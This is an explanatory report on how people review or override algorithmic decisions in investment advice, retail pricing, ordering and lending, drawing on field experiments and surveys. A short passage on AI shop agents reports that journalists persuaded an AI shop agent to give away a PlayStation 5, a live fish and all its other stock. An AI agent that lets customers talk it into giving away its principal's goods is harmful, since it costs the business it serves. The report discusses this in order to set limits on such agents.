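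A bank may rely on what the client tells it unless it knows, or ought to know, that the information is plainly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete. AI may make this defence harder to use. If a note-taking tool recorded the conversation about the farm and filed it under her name, the bank will struggle to argue that it couldn't have known.

Under the same rules, a firm's responsibility for the suitability assessment "shall not be reduced by the use of an electronic system". ESMA's *MiFID II supervisory briefing on suitability* (2019) covers both tools that clients use and tools that only the adviser sees.

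ESMA's *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) applies these duties to AI in services for retail clients (under MiFID II, any client who isn't a professional). It holds the management body responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them, and lists excessive reliance on AI by firms and clients as a risk. Firms should check beforehand that the information going into the system is accurate, and check the results often enough afterwards. They should also test the tools under extreme market conditions and keep records of the data, the algorithms and any changes. The statement also covers staff who use outside chatbots without management's knowledge, such as an adviser who pastes a client's letter into one to get a quick reply.

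Neither the rules nor the statement requires a person to approve each recommendation. A bank may let software advise on its own if the software assesses suitability properly, so the bank has to decide whether a banker's approval is worth paying for.

This law nearly changed in November 2026. Mulder (2026) reports in *EU Friday* that the European Parliament passed half of a package on retail investment and voted down the other half, a directive. The package would have let advisers skip assessing a client's investment knowledge when they recommended diversified, simple and cheap products, according to Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized Issue 1* (2026). Approval had seemed almost certain, but members objected to too much bureaucracy and too little protection, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* (2026). Advisers and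 their software therefore still have to apply all three tests, even to an ordinary index fund.

### An experiment at a German savings bank

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested what a banker adds to the quality of AI advice and to its effect on customers. They worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in other people's personal loans.

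The researchers trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans from a lending platform. The network used seven facts about each loan, including the interest rate and the borrower's income and occupation, and predicted defaults with 73% accuracy on loans not used in training. It rated each loan on a seven-step risk scale and recommended investing if the expected payoff exceeded that of keeping the money.

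In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers from two branches judged ten loans each, drawn from a set of 24. They gave a risk rating and a recommendation, then saw the AI's risk rating but not its recommendation, and could revise both answers. They earned €10 for each correct recommendation among two answers chosen at random. The bankers used the AI's rating without simply copying it, as their recommendations agreed with the AI's in about 58% of cases before they saw the rating and 70% afterward.

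The bankers' final recommendations were about three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say didn't compromise the advice. But the study had only 27 bankers, and its figures are also compatible with a loss of accuracy of up to about eight points.

For the second stage, the researchers picked ten of the loans and used the bankers' most common answers for each. These differed from the AI's answers on six risk ratings and two recommendations. The bankers rejected a care worker's loan that the AI had recommended and accepted an engineer's loan that it had rejected. Both borrowers repaid, so the bankers and the AI were each right about one of these two loans and seven of the ten overall. Using the most common answer removes individual bankers' occasional mistakes, so one banker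 working alone might do worse.

#### Three labels

Research assistants recruited 137 customers in the two branches in October and November 2021. Each customer could stake €100 of the researchers' money on each loan, and decided once before and once after receiving advice. At least one participant in ten was to receive the actual result of one decision. The researchers left out seven customers who had given the same answer every time, and had assigned the others at random to these labels:

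| Who the advice came from, according to the label | Real source | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | The AI | 45 |
| A bank manager who worked with an AI | Bankers with the AI | 42 |
| A bank manager | The same bankers with the AI | 43 |

On the four loans where both sources gave identical advice, 79% of final decisions followed it when the label named a banker and an AI, compared with 68% when it named only the AI. After adjusting for differences between customers, Yang and colleagues estimate that naming the banker as well raised this share by 15.5 percentage points. The estimated effect was larger for riskier loans (21 points) than for safer ones (9 points), but that difference could be due to chance.

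Customers who read only about a bank manager followed the advice at least as often as those who knew he had used an AI. So a banker's involvement was enough to get this result, and customers don't seem to have reasoned that two advisers are better than one.

#### Where the extra earnings came from

Yang and colleagues also report that payoffs were 44.92% higher with the banker-and-AI label than with the AI label. They analysed the logarithm of the payoff, so this figure is not the rise in average euros. The logarithm gives very heavy weight to a payoff of zero, which a customer got from investing in a loan that defaulted.

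The estimate also comes from only four of the ten loans. It compares customers who saw the same advice about the same loan under different labels, and for the other six loans the advice changed along with the label. The advice happened to be right on all four, as borrowers repaid the two loans it recommended and defaulted on the two it warned against. If 21 more customers in every 100 stay out of a loan that defaults, together they keep €2,100, which is nearly all of the gain.

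Over all ten loans, the advice was worth much less. From the loan terms the researchers published, a customer's average payoff per €100 stake can be worked out:

| What the customer does | Average payoff per loan |
|---|---|
| Never invests | €100 |
| Always follows the AI | €107 |
| Always follows the bankers | €111 |
| Invests in every loan | €112 |

Across the three groups, real customers averaged about €115 per loan before the advice and €111 after it. Both sources had warned against a loan to a self-employed borrower that would have turned €100 into €231. Ten loans are too few to judge the advice, and a cautious customer may reasonably prefer fewer total losses to a higher average. But the experiment is stronger evidence that a banker gets customers to follow advice than that following it makes them richer.

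#### Why customers followed the banker

The text that mentioned a bank manager also included a promise that his commission gave him no reason to mislead the customer. The AI text had no such promise, so the labels differed in more than the banker's involvement. In 2024, Yang and colleagues therefore ran an online experiment with 100 German speakers and analysed the data from 87 of them. Everyone saw the same ten loans and the same advice, with descriptions of similar length, and learned that the adviser was right in about 70% of cases, so that only the named source differed.

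The banker still had an effect, but at 7 points it was about half as large. Before learning who would advise them, participants expected a banker with an AI to be right 76% of the time, an AI alone 69% and a banker alone 65%. These expectations didn't explain who followed the advice.

Emotional trust did help to explain it. The researchers measured this by asking how comfortable and content people felt about relying on the adviser. A banker's involvement raised emotional trust among participants who were unsure of their own decisions, but not among confident ones. People with more of this trust followed the advice more often.

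This evidence is suggestive. The researchers tested five possible explanations on 87 people, and only emotional trust stood out. They also asked about emotional trust after the final decisions, so some participants may have said they felt comfortable because they had already followed the advice.

### Why the effect would extend to poor advice

If comfort makes people follow advice, they will follow bad advice about as readily as good advice, as long as they can't see that it is bad. A customer who feels unsure about a loan is also badly placed to notice a mistake. The AI and the bankers both recommended one of the ten loans, €12,000 to another care worker, and the borrower defaulted. If a banker's name persuades 15 more customers in 100 to follow a recommendation like that, 15 more people lose their stake.

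Yang and colleagues warn that misplaced trust in the banker could lead customers to rely on poor advice. The branch experiment couldn't test this, because the advice was right on all four loans that show the label's effect. In the online experiment, the 7-point figure is an average over seven right recommendations and three wrong ones.

A token reviewer therefore does more harm in investment advice than at a loan desk. A loan officer who confirms every refusal unread adds nothing to the decision, but an adviser who signs an unread proposal makes it more persuasive, which may benefit the bank. The bankers in the experiment earned money for being right, whereas some advisers earn a commission on what they sell.

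The results don't transfer easily to private banking. The participants were ordinary branch customers or people online, and the researchers gave them the money to invest, €100 per loan in the branches and £0.75 per loan online. The labels didn't name the banker behind the advice. The recommendations were for a "typical customer", so nobody checked whether a loan suited the person reading about it. The owner of the printing company is deciding about her whole fortune with a banker she may have known for years. That could make her trust him more or hire a second adviser.

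### Advice from language models

The German experiment used a model that returned a rating. Clients can now ask a chatbot for an entire financial plan, and about half of the people surveyed for *AI Financial Advice* (2026) reported using language models for financial advice. The advice they got varied with gender, financial literacy and experience with AI, partly because of what they asked. Two advisers at a bank who describe the same client in different words may likewise receive different proposals. The bank can reduce this variation by having the tool take the client's details from her file instead of from the adviser's description.

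*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI recommendations change people's investment choices. The study asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products. Each then received one of two fixed AI recommendations, aggressive or conservative, and could revise their allocation. Four in five revised it, nearly always moving towards the recommendation, typically about half of the way.

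About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. For example, if one recommendation put 80% into risky products and the other 30%, the final portfolios would differ by roughly 18 percentage points. The recommendations changed how much risk people took, but the researchers detected no change in the return people could expect for that risk. Neither recommendation was better in general, so the right choice depended on whether the level of risk suited the person, which is what a suitability check assesses.

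Both studies are about clients, while the material on advisers is mainly designs and principles. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) describes an assistant that prepares meeting briefs, summarises past conversations and drafts follow-up messages, while separate calculators do the arithmetic. This makes review easier, because software can check every figure in a draft letter against the calculator's result, leaving the adviser to judge the words. In June 2026, the international standards body for financial planners issued guidance that using AI doesn't change a planner's responsibility to clients. Two thirds of planning firms already use AI, according to *Global CFP body says using AI doesn’t change responsibility to clients* (Randall, 2026).

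#### A bank's own account

Banks publish descriptions of their adviser tools partly to advertise them. *The AI-First Wealth Manager*, an article on the website of the Singaporean bank DBS, is a cautious example, though according to its disclaimer it gives the author's personal view and not the bank's policy. It proposes using AI before a client meeting to gather the portfolio data, research, suitability rules and past meeting notes and to prepare the next steps, leaving the judgement to the adviser.

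The article also argues that an agent's approval threshold should depend on whether it summarises, recommends or executes, but it doesn't say what the thresholds should be. For the owner of the printing company, a bank might check a sample of the summaries, have the adviser read every recommendation, and let an agent place an order only after she has agreed to it. Checking only a sample is risky, because an unchecked summary that leaves out the farm would spoil the recommendation based on it.

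ZHAW's *Artificial Intelligence in Swiss Private Banking*, an opinion piece from a Swiss university of applied sciences, divides work between AI and people by subject. Under this division, AI could support meeting preparation, portfolio monitoring and suitability checks, while people handle family matters, succession and the sale of a business. These categories overlap. For example, a client's farm can be a family matter and also the reason the portfolio fails its suitability check.

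## Pricing and ordering in shops

Researchers have studied two shop decisions closely: how much stock to order, and when and how far to cut a price. A shop usually learns from its sales within weeks whether a manager was right to overrule the software, so it can test overrides much faster than a bank can.

### From forecast to sale

In both pricing and ordering, software forecasts demand and uses the forecast to recommend a price or an order, which a manager may change. The new price then goes on the label, or the order goes to the supplier. The sales that follow feed the next forecast.

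*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes how Zalando, a European online fashion shop, sets discounts. Each week, software forecasts demand for every product in each country at 15 levels of discount. A second program picks the discounts that should earn the most profit, within limits such as a maximum weekly price change. Category managers, who know the fashion market, can then propose a lower price but not a higher one. Pricing managers approve these proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only whether the overall level of discount fits the country's targets, not whether each product needs its discount.

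Checking every decision would rarely save a shop money. Suppose a store places 2,000 orders a week, and 5% of them are wrong at a cost of €4 each. The errors cost €400. If a manager earning €24 an hour spends one minute on each order, the checking costs €800, twice what it could save. The loss also falls mostly on the shop. A customer who finds no strawberries can buy raspberries or go to another shop, while a wrongly refused borrower may pay more for a loan for years.

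The manager therefore steps in only where she sees a reason, and what matters is whether she picks the right places.

### Buyers who kept slow sellers

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested how letting buyers override a tool's recommendations affected profit at a US chain that sells replacement car parts. The tool flagged slow-selling parts for removal from particular stores, and the chain's buyers rejected more than half of its recommendations. The chain then followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. The trial covered more than 30,000 products and lasted 12 months because stock in this trade turns over only about once a year.

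The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. But they raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The overall result was negative because most car parts are mature or in decline.

A new part has no sales history for the software to learn from. While a car is under warranty, dealers do the repairs and buy parts directly from the manufacturer, so the manufacturer knows early which parts sell. Buyers hear this informally from their contacts. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that overrides help when historical data are limited or uncertainty is high. Overrides can do harm when managers respond to pressure from others or have the wrong incentives.

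Incentives may also explain some overrides in supermarkets. *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment* (2010) points out that store managers may ignore order advice if the system minimises costs but their incentives reward something else. A manager who gets complaints about empty shelves but not about waste will order too much. Managers can also get the timing wrong. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers put off orders that the system recommended and ordered early, when it recommended nothing.

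### Correcting the forecast instead of the order

Kesavan and Kushwaha later ran another trial at a car-parts chain, with Steele, and got the opposite result (*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, 2025). In this trial, merchants could change the demand forecast, which the software then used to calculate how much to stock. Profitability was 4.92% higher than under full automation.

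One explanation is that merchants know things about demand but are poor at turning that knowledge into order quantities. Results from an experimental method by Flicker (2025) support this. The method asks managers for a forecast, corrects their typical biases and calculates the order. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an editorial in *Management Science*, it did better across eight experiments than either managers' own orders or the algorithms. But the two car-parts trials also differed in which parts they covered. The earlier one covered only parts that the tool recommended removing, so the buyers were mostly trying to keep parts that sold poorly.

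Most of the merchants' gains came from the products that had earned the most gross profit the year before. Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix divides 17,476 products into ten equal groups by that profit, and the top two groups produced 97% of the net gain. The merchants' changes lost money in three of the lower groups, although one of those losses was only borderline significant. Blocking changes in these three groups would have made the total gain about a tenth larger.

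The merchants changed forecasts about as often for the more profitable half of established products (82%) as for the less profitable half (79%). Their changes seem to have made forecasts more accurate for the more profitable products and less accurate for the rest, so the average error hardly changed. A chain that judged its merchants by average accuracy would have concluded that they added nothing for established products, and would have missed the profit they made.

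*Forecast value added in demand planning* pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially when they were large, while upward adjustments were more likely to reduce accuracy.

### Managers who cut prices too soon

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied clearance sales at the fashion chain Zara. Zara's software recommended weekly price cuts that would bring in the most revenue, and one manager per country made the final decision. In a 2008 pilot, the software had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. By the winter sale of 2010, managers followed its recommendations in 61% of cases in countries where Zara owned the stores, and in 46% of cases in franchise countries, where a local company ran them. Managers often cut prices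 that the software had recommended leaving alone.

The managers' pay rose with revenue, so they had no obvious financial reason to do this. They were still following an old rule of thumb to sell everything before the sale ended. Suppose a country has 100 jackets left. At €30 all of them sell, for €3,000. At €40 only 80 sell, but they bring in €3,200. The software leaves the price at €40, while a manager who sees unsold jackets cuts it to €30. In the data, each extra week that the stock was likely to last made managers about one percentage point more likely to depart from the advice.

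When they had more prices to set, managers in countries where Zara owns the shops departed from the advice more often, partly because they liked to merge price groups to simplify the work. Franchise managers departed from it slightly less often when they had more prices to set.

Zara changed the screen twice. It first added a score from 0 to 100 for the revenue earned so far, which made no clear difference. A year later it added the manager's own score from the same point in the previous year, so a manager with a score of 62, which means little on its own, could see that she had 66 a year earlier. Adherence in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points compared with countries where Zara runs its own shops.

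Every country got the new screen at once, so this wasn't a randomised trial. The biggest improvement, 15 points, was among the managers who had followed the advice least, while those who had followed it most fell by about 5 points. Some of that pattern would appear even without a new screen, because unusually high and low figures tend to move back towards the average.

#### Blocking the price cuts at Zalando

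Huelden and colleagues, three of whom worked at Zalando, used the pricing software to predict the difference in profit margin between its own price and the manager's, and ranked the managers' price cuts by that prediction. In the worse half, which covered about 32,900 products in 12 countries, they secretly blocked a random selection of the cuts for 15 days. Blocking the cuts raised prices by 30%, reduced revenue by 60% and increased profit by 237%. The profit increase was so large partly because these products had been earning very little.

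The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every price cut in the treatment group for 13 days. Among products whose prices managers had wanted to cut, revenue fell by 38% with no significant change in overall profit. But blocking the cuts that the software ranked in the better half did reduce profit, so the managers who wanted those cuts had known something useful.

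Zalando could therefore let the software block the price cuts forecast to do worst. This reverses the usual checkpoint, in which a person reviews the software's decisions. If the forecast has missed a change in fashion, the software may block cuts by the managers who noticed it. Two weeks is also a short test, because a coat that stays unsold at full price in October may need a deeper cut in January.

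#### Advice that anticipates the override

A firm can also adapt its software's advice to the people who carry it out. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied packers in the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, who departed from the software's packing instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some packers had better information, for example that a coat would squash into a smaller space. Others couldn't or wouldn't follow a complicated arrangement, so they used a larger box.

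The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, this reduced the share of targeted packages that workers moved to larger boxes from 29.5% to 23.8%, and reduced the packing time for those packages by 4.5%. When many workers override the software in the same situation, the software may have a fault.

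### Judging 200 changed orders

In a hypothetical example, a supermarket manager changes 200 of 2,000 recommended orders in a week. The chain judges a change by comparing the profit from her order with the profit the recommended order would have made.

Suppose ordering software recommends 40 punnets of strawberries, but a shop manager orders 60 because of a street festival. Each punnet earns €1 if it sells and costs €2 if it rots. If customers buy 55, her order makes €55 − €10 = €45, which is €5 more than the recommended order would have made. If they buy only 45, it makes €45 − €30 = €15, which is €25 less.

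Adding up all 200 changes by product group gives this:

| Product group | Changes | Changes that helped | Effect on profit | Per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New products | 30 | 19 | +€240 | +€8.00 |
| Fresh food, order reduced | 30 | 20 | +€200 | +€6.67 |
| Fresh food, order increased | 40 | 16 | −€60 | −€1.50 |
| Established packaged goods | 80 | 30 | −€280 | −€3.50 |
| Promotions | 20 | 9 | −€20 | −€1.00 |
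| All | 200 | 94 | +€80 | +€0.40 |

Fewer than half of her changes helped, but together they made money because the helpful ones gained more than the others lost. The gain was still less than the cost of her time, which was €160 for 200 changes at two minutes each and €24 an hour. If she changed only the first two groups, she would earn the store €440 for €48 of work.

One week of data is too little to base a rule on. If the value of a single change typically varies by about €20 either way, the average for 30 changes has a margin of error of about €7, so the result for reduced fresh orders could be due to chance. After twelve similar weeks, that margin falls to about €2. The gains in the first two groups and the loss on packaged goods would then be clear, but the results for increased fresh orders and promotions would still be too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

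#### What the sales don't show

Sales measure demand only when the product doesn't sell out. Suppose the manager cuts the strawberry order from 40 punnets to 20 and sells out by two o'clock. If the chain assumes that demand was also 20, the recommended order would have lost €20 after waste, and her change appears to have saved €40. But if customers wanted 38 punnets, the recommended order would have made €34 against her €20, and her change cost €14. Treating sales as demand overstates the benefit of every cut that leads to a sell-out, so the €200 in the table may be partly false.

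The remedy, which the car-parts chain used, is for the ordering system to ignore a random fifth of the manager's changes so that the chain can compare profit on those with profit on the rest. Even then, the order for one product can affect sales of another. Customers who find no strawberries, for example, buy raspberries, which makes the raspberry order look better than it was. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) shows that such links can bias a simple comparison, and proposes randomising over both products and time. Zalando randomised whole clusters of similar products for the same reason.

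#### The rule that follows

After twelve weeks, with a random fifth of changes ignored, the chain might write this:

| Product group | Who may change the order |
|---|---|
| New products | Store manager, freely, for the first three months |
| Fresh food, reductions | Store manager, as long as the random comparison still shows a gain |
| Fresh food, increases | Store manager, if she names a local reason such as a festival |
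| Established packaged goods | Nobody in the store, but the manager may correct the stock count |
| Promotions | Central buyer, who knows the advertising plan |

Even where a manager can't choose the order quantity, she needs a way to correct the stock count. If the system shows 30 tins on a shelf that thieves have emptied, it won't order more. The chain should also review the ordering rule when it replaces the forecasting software, because the new program may have different weaknesses.

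### Agents that order and set prices

Good field studies of generative AI in pricing and ordering are still scarce. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) ran an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing company Gap Inc., but it graded documents, not pricing or ordering decisions. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) had people in a classroom play an ordering game in three ways: deciding after seeing a formula's advice, deciding after a language model had also worked on that advice, or guiding the language model in words. The third way suits a store manager who knows a festival is coming but not how many punnets of fruit the shop will sell because of it.

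*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put language-model agents in charge of a simulated supermarket, where they set prices, chose suppliers and restocked shelves. Only a few models lasted the full run, and the best ended well behind the ideal policy. The agents gathered too little evidence and didn't stick to a consistent plan. Stronger models have come out since the study appeared in June, so the results may not apply to current ones, but they are still a reason to test an agent over a long simulated run before launch.

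Real trials show which limits an agent needs. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a trial in which the startup Andon Labs gave an agent based on Google's Gemini a $21,000 budget to run a café in Stockholm. The agent ordered too much bread on some days and missed the order deadline on others. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. In the first few weeks it spent over $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of goods, though some of the spending went on setup.

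An Andon Labs employee suspected that the agent forgot earlier orders when they no longer fitted into the text it could process at one time. Checking orders against the stock count and the menu would have stopped the napkin purchase, but a spending limit would not have, because napkins are cheap. The ordering system should therefore store the stock count and menu itself, rather than rely on the agent's memory, and refer unusual orders to a person.

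Prices need a limit that the AI agent can't override. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded an AI shop agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its other stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). If the till refuses any price below a set minimum, customers can't get free goods by persuading the agent.

Andon Labs did involve people in a more serious decision. An agent at its San Francisco shop recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and people reviewed and carried out the decision (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*).

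### When profit is the wrong test

Measuring overrides by profit works only while the shop bears the cost of a mistake. Suppose a chain sells baby formula that costs it €11 a tin. The software sets the price at €14 where a rival is nearby and €17 in a village with no other shop. At the higher price, the village shop's sales fall only from 50 tins a week to 48, so its weekly profit rises from €150 to €288.

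When a store manager puts the price back to €14, the records now list her override as costing €138 a week. A rule based on profit would stop her from overriding the price, even though parents who can't drive to another shop are paying €3 more for the same tin.

Something similar may be hidden in the Zalando results. The category managers always proposed the same discount in every country, while the algorithm set prices country by country. Blocking the managers made prices differ more between countries. Huelden and colleagues treat uniform pricing as a weakness because it can cost profit, but some customers would call it fair. (Zalando doesn't set personal prices for individual customers.)

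Leaving prices to people doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Jain (2024) found that street vendors in Delhi charged women and couples 4–38% more on average than men.

The right checkpoint comes before the software sets any prices. Someone who doesn't earn a bonus on margins decides which customer data the software may use and how much the price of essentials may differ between shops, say 5%. The software enforces both limits. Each month, the same person compares what customers in different areas and groups actually paid, because checking prices one by one would miss differences between groups, as it would with a biased credit model. Where the law requires a notice about personalised prices, they can also use the comparison to confirm that the notices are in the right places.

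### What a bank can borrow

The most useful idea for a bank is to let staff correct the facts that go into a calculation. If the nurse's loan officer could have corrected her starting date, her default score would have dropped far enough for him to approve the loan himself. The bank would need to keep the payslip as proof, since an officer who earns a bonus per loan has an incentive to make corrections that get loans approved.

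Banks can also sort overrides by type of applicant and compare them with later repayments. This will take years, compared with weeks for a supermarket, and banks may never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Random tests are also harder to justify in banking. A supermarket that randomly ignores a manager's change risks a few punnets of fruit, but a bank that randomly ignored an officer's approval would refuse someone it had good reason to think would repay. A more decent test would be to lend small sums to some applicants whom the officer or the model would refuse, provided the loans wouldn't push them into debts they can't manage.

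A chain can stop a store manager from changing the AI's decisions about tinned tomatoes because her changes lose money on average. If a bank stops its staff from changing the AI's decisions about a group of borrowers, an applicant in that group who uses her right to a human review will get a reviewer who can't change the decision.

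## What loan records, surveys and interviews show

A lender's records show repayment only for applicants it approved, so they don't show which refused applicants would have repaid. Every study of such records has this gap, including studies of how well loan officers review AI recommendations.

### Refusals that nobody can check

Two invented banks each receive 1,000 applications:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
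|---|---|---|
| Approved, repaid | 760 | 760 |
| Approved, defaulted | 40 | 40 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 100 | 180 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 100 | 20 |

Neither bank has the last two rows in its files. In the first two rows, the banks look equally good, with 800 loans each and a default rate of 5%, but Bank B turned away 80 more good customers.

When a loan officer refuses someone the model would have approved, there are no repayments to show whether she was right. Her decision can be checked only if she approves someone the model would have refused, so an officer who wants a clean record can refuse whenever she is in doubt.

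Besides making small test loans, a bank can learn more about the applicants it refused by checking credit records to see whether they repaid other lenders. The nurse whom the bank wrongly refused borrowed from her car dealer at 13%. If she repays that loan, she would very probably have repaid the bank at 7%. If she defaults, the record is less useful, because she might have managed the cheaper loan. Credit records are no use for refused applicants who didn't borrow elsewhere.

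If the bank assigns files to officers at random, it can also compare strict officers with lenient ones. Suppose each gets 1,000 files. The strict officer approves 800, of which 32 default, and the lenient one approves 850, of which 42 default. The 50 extra loans brought ten extra defaults, so the strict officer probably refused about 40 people who would have repaid. This comparison works only if the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one does, and it doesn't show whether applicants refused by both would have repaid.

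### What officers miss in the data

In a University of Chicago doctoral thesis, *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, Liu (2020) studied a large Chinese lender to small businesses. Between 2011 and 2015, the lender received about 32,000 applications a year and approved about 14,000, so more than half of its applicants left no repayment record. It had no credit model and charged everyone about the same interest. Its officers mainly decided how much to lend, and the system assigned files to them at random.

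Liu avoided the problem of refused applicants by asking only whether the lender could have divided its money better among the people it approved. Liu trained a machine-learning model on some of the loans to predict repayment. On the rest, giving larger loans to the borrowers it rated safer would have raised profit by at least 38%. That figure depends on Liu's estimate of how a loan's size affects its outcome, because the larger loans were never made.

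The 28 officers in the study each used between 25 and 56 pieces of information, although 147 helped to predict repayment. They also tended to weigh each fact separately, so they mostly missed how facts combine. For example, an applicant's education might matter a lot in one trade and hardly at all in another.

The loan officers also overreacted to alarming figures, such as a sudden fall in cash flow, by lending too little to borrowers who had them. Of the borrowers who defaulted, 28.1% had at least one such figure, compared with 15.8% of those who didn't. If one borrower in ten defaults, a borrower with an alarming figure has about a 16.5% chance of defaulting, so about five out of six of these borrowers still repay.

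But the same figures prompted officers to gather more soft information, for example by ringing the borrower to ask what had happened. Liu measured soft information as the part of each decision that the recorded data couldn't explain, and this measure strongly predicted how loans turned out. Liu then trained a model on loans handled by the officers best at gathering soft information. That model made better decisions than either the officers or the first model.

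### Officers who decide after the AI

Liu's officers worked without a model, so the thesis can't show what they would have added to one. Chen and colleagues studied a lender in Zhejiang, China, where officers made the decisions until 2020 and software made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back to work with the software, partly because a new 24% cap on interest stopped it from charging risky borrowers more. It also wanted to lend to a broader range of small businesses, for which soft information presumably matters more.

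The AI now uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The system sends the file to a randomly chosen officer, who meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee handling the application. The officer then decides and has to write down the reasons.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. They compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. The officers were more generous than the AI:

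| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term | 17 months | 25 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

Profit was about 9% higher with the officers' changes, but credit limits were also 27% higher. As a share of the amount borrowed, the average gain was only 0.2%, and the changes reduced profit on 43% of loans.

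Even the 0.2% deserves caution, because most of the difference in profit came from lending more, and in this calculation a bigger loan adds profit as long as it earns more than the rate at which banks lend to each other. Very few borrowers defaulted, so the researchers couldn't test whether officers prevented defaults. Repayment is high partly because China has no personal bankruptcy. The company's debt collectors may also put pressure on borrowers by contacting their relatives and business partners, and a loan repaid out of shame still counts as a success.

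#### When officers added more or less

The researchers' main interest was in why officers did better on some loans than on others. They used the officers' written notes to identify soft information, and found these differences in added profit compared with other loans:

| Feature of the loan | What it is meant to indicate | Yuan per 100,000 borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Notes mention family support | Soft information | +460 |
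| Notes explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | Soft information | +440 |
| Long notes | Soft information | +366 |
| Existing client or acquaintance made a referral | Soft information | +219 |
| Notes discuss business prospects | Soft information | +215 |
| Officer and borrower share a hometown | Poor incentives | −998 |
| Officer is behind colleagues on approvals | Poor incentives | −700 |
| Application came through a remote area | Poor incentives | −596 |
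| Borrower also has loans elsewhere | Algorithm aversion | −1,465 |
| Officer asked for data the AI had already used | Algorithm aversion | −481 |
| Approval came just before or after a holiday | Fatigue | −385 |
| Approval came in the busiest hours | Fatigue | −233 |

The middle column gives the researchers' interpretation, which is least convincing for algorithm aversion. Chen and colleagues reason that because the AI is better than people at complicated cases, officers who keep changing its terms for borrowers with several loans must distrust it. But those officers may just be bad at complicated cases. An officer who asks to see a business permit may also be doing what a good reviewer should.

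Most of the soft-information results depend on the researchers' assumption that customers borrow more when their credit limit is higher. Chen and colleagues report in their slides that when they assumed instead that customers would have borrowed the same amount, up to the AI's limit, three of the five soft-information effects became too small to distinguish from chance. Both fatigue effects also disappeared, but all three incentive effects remained clear. The study is therefore stronger evidence that bad incentives worsen an officer's decisions than that soft information improves them.

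#### A new bonus rule

The company displayed officers' approvals on a large screen in the meeting room as they happened. It did not explicitly consider loan quality when evaluating officers until July 2024, when it began giving equal weight to how many loans they approved and how many of their recent loans had defaulted.

The cost of a shared hometown then fell from about 1,570 yuan per 100,000 borrowed to about 310, which was no longer clearly different from zero. The cost of falling behind colleagues rose from about 600 yuan to 940. Approvals in the busiest hours had cost nothing before but now cost about 600 yuan. Perhaps officers who worried more about each loan also tired faster.

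This evidence alone isn't enough reason for a bank to copy the rule. The company separated its loan department from its sales department at around the same time, and either change could have made officers less willing to do favours.

### Did the reviewer see the risk or cause it?

If loan records show that a reviewer raised a borrower's interest rate and the borrower then defaulted, the reviewer may have noticed a real risk, or the higher payments may have caused the default.

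This matters for the LendingClub study described with the loan experiments, in which the platform sent randomly chosen borrowers to human verification and their interest rates went up. To separate the two explanations, Woo and colleagues used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding, which presumably changed rates for reasons unrelated to any particular borrower. They concluded that the reviewers had mostly recognised existing risk. That is plausible for small increases, since raising the rate on a three-year loan of $10,000 from 12% to 14% adds about $10 a month.

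Increases made only out of caution are harder to spot, because a safe borrower who pays $10 a month too much and never misses a payment looks like a success in the records.

### What firms report in surveys

Loan records come from a few lenders that give researchers access. Surveys cover many more firms but depend on what someone at each firm chooses to report.

The Bank of England's 2024 survey of 118 firms also found that 84% of those using AI had someone accountable for their AI framework. The person accountable for a bank's AI policy isn't necessarily accountable for individual decisions, such as the decision to refuse the nurse.

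In the survey, 72% of firms named executive leadership as accountable for particular uses of AI and their outputs, 64% named developers and data scientists, and 57% named the business staff who used the system. Most firms reported three or more accountable people or bodies. A bank with three people accountable for one decision has the same problem as the bank whose credit and data science chiefs each waited for the other to act. Nearly half of firms (46%) also said they only partly understood the AI they used.

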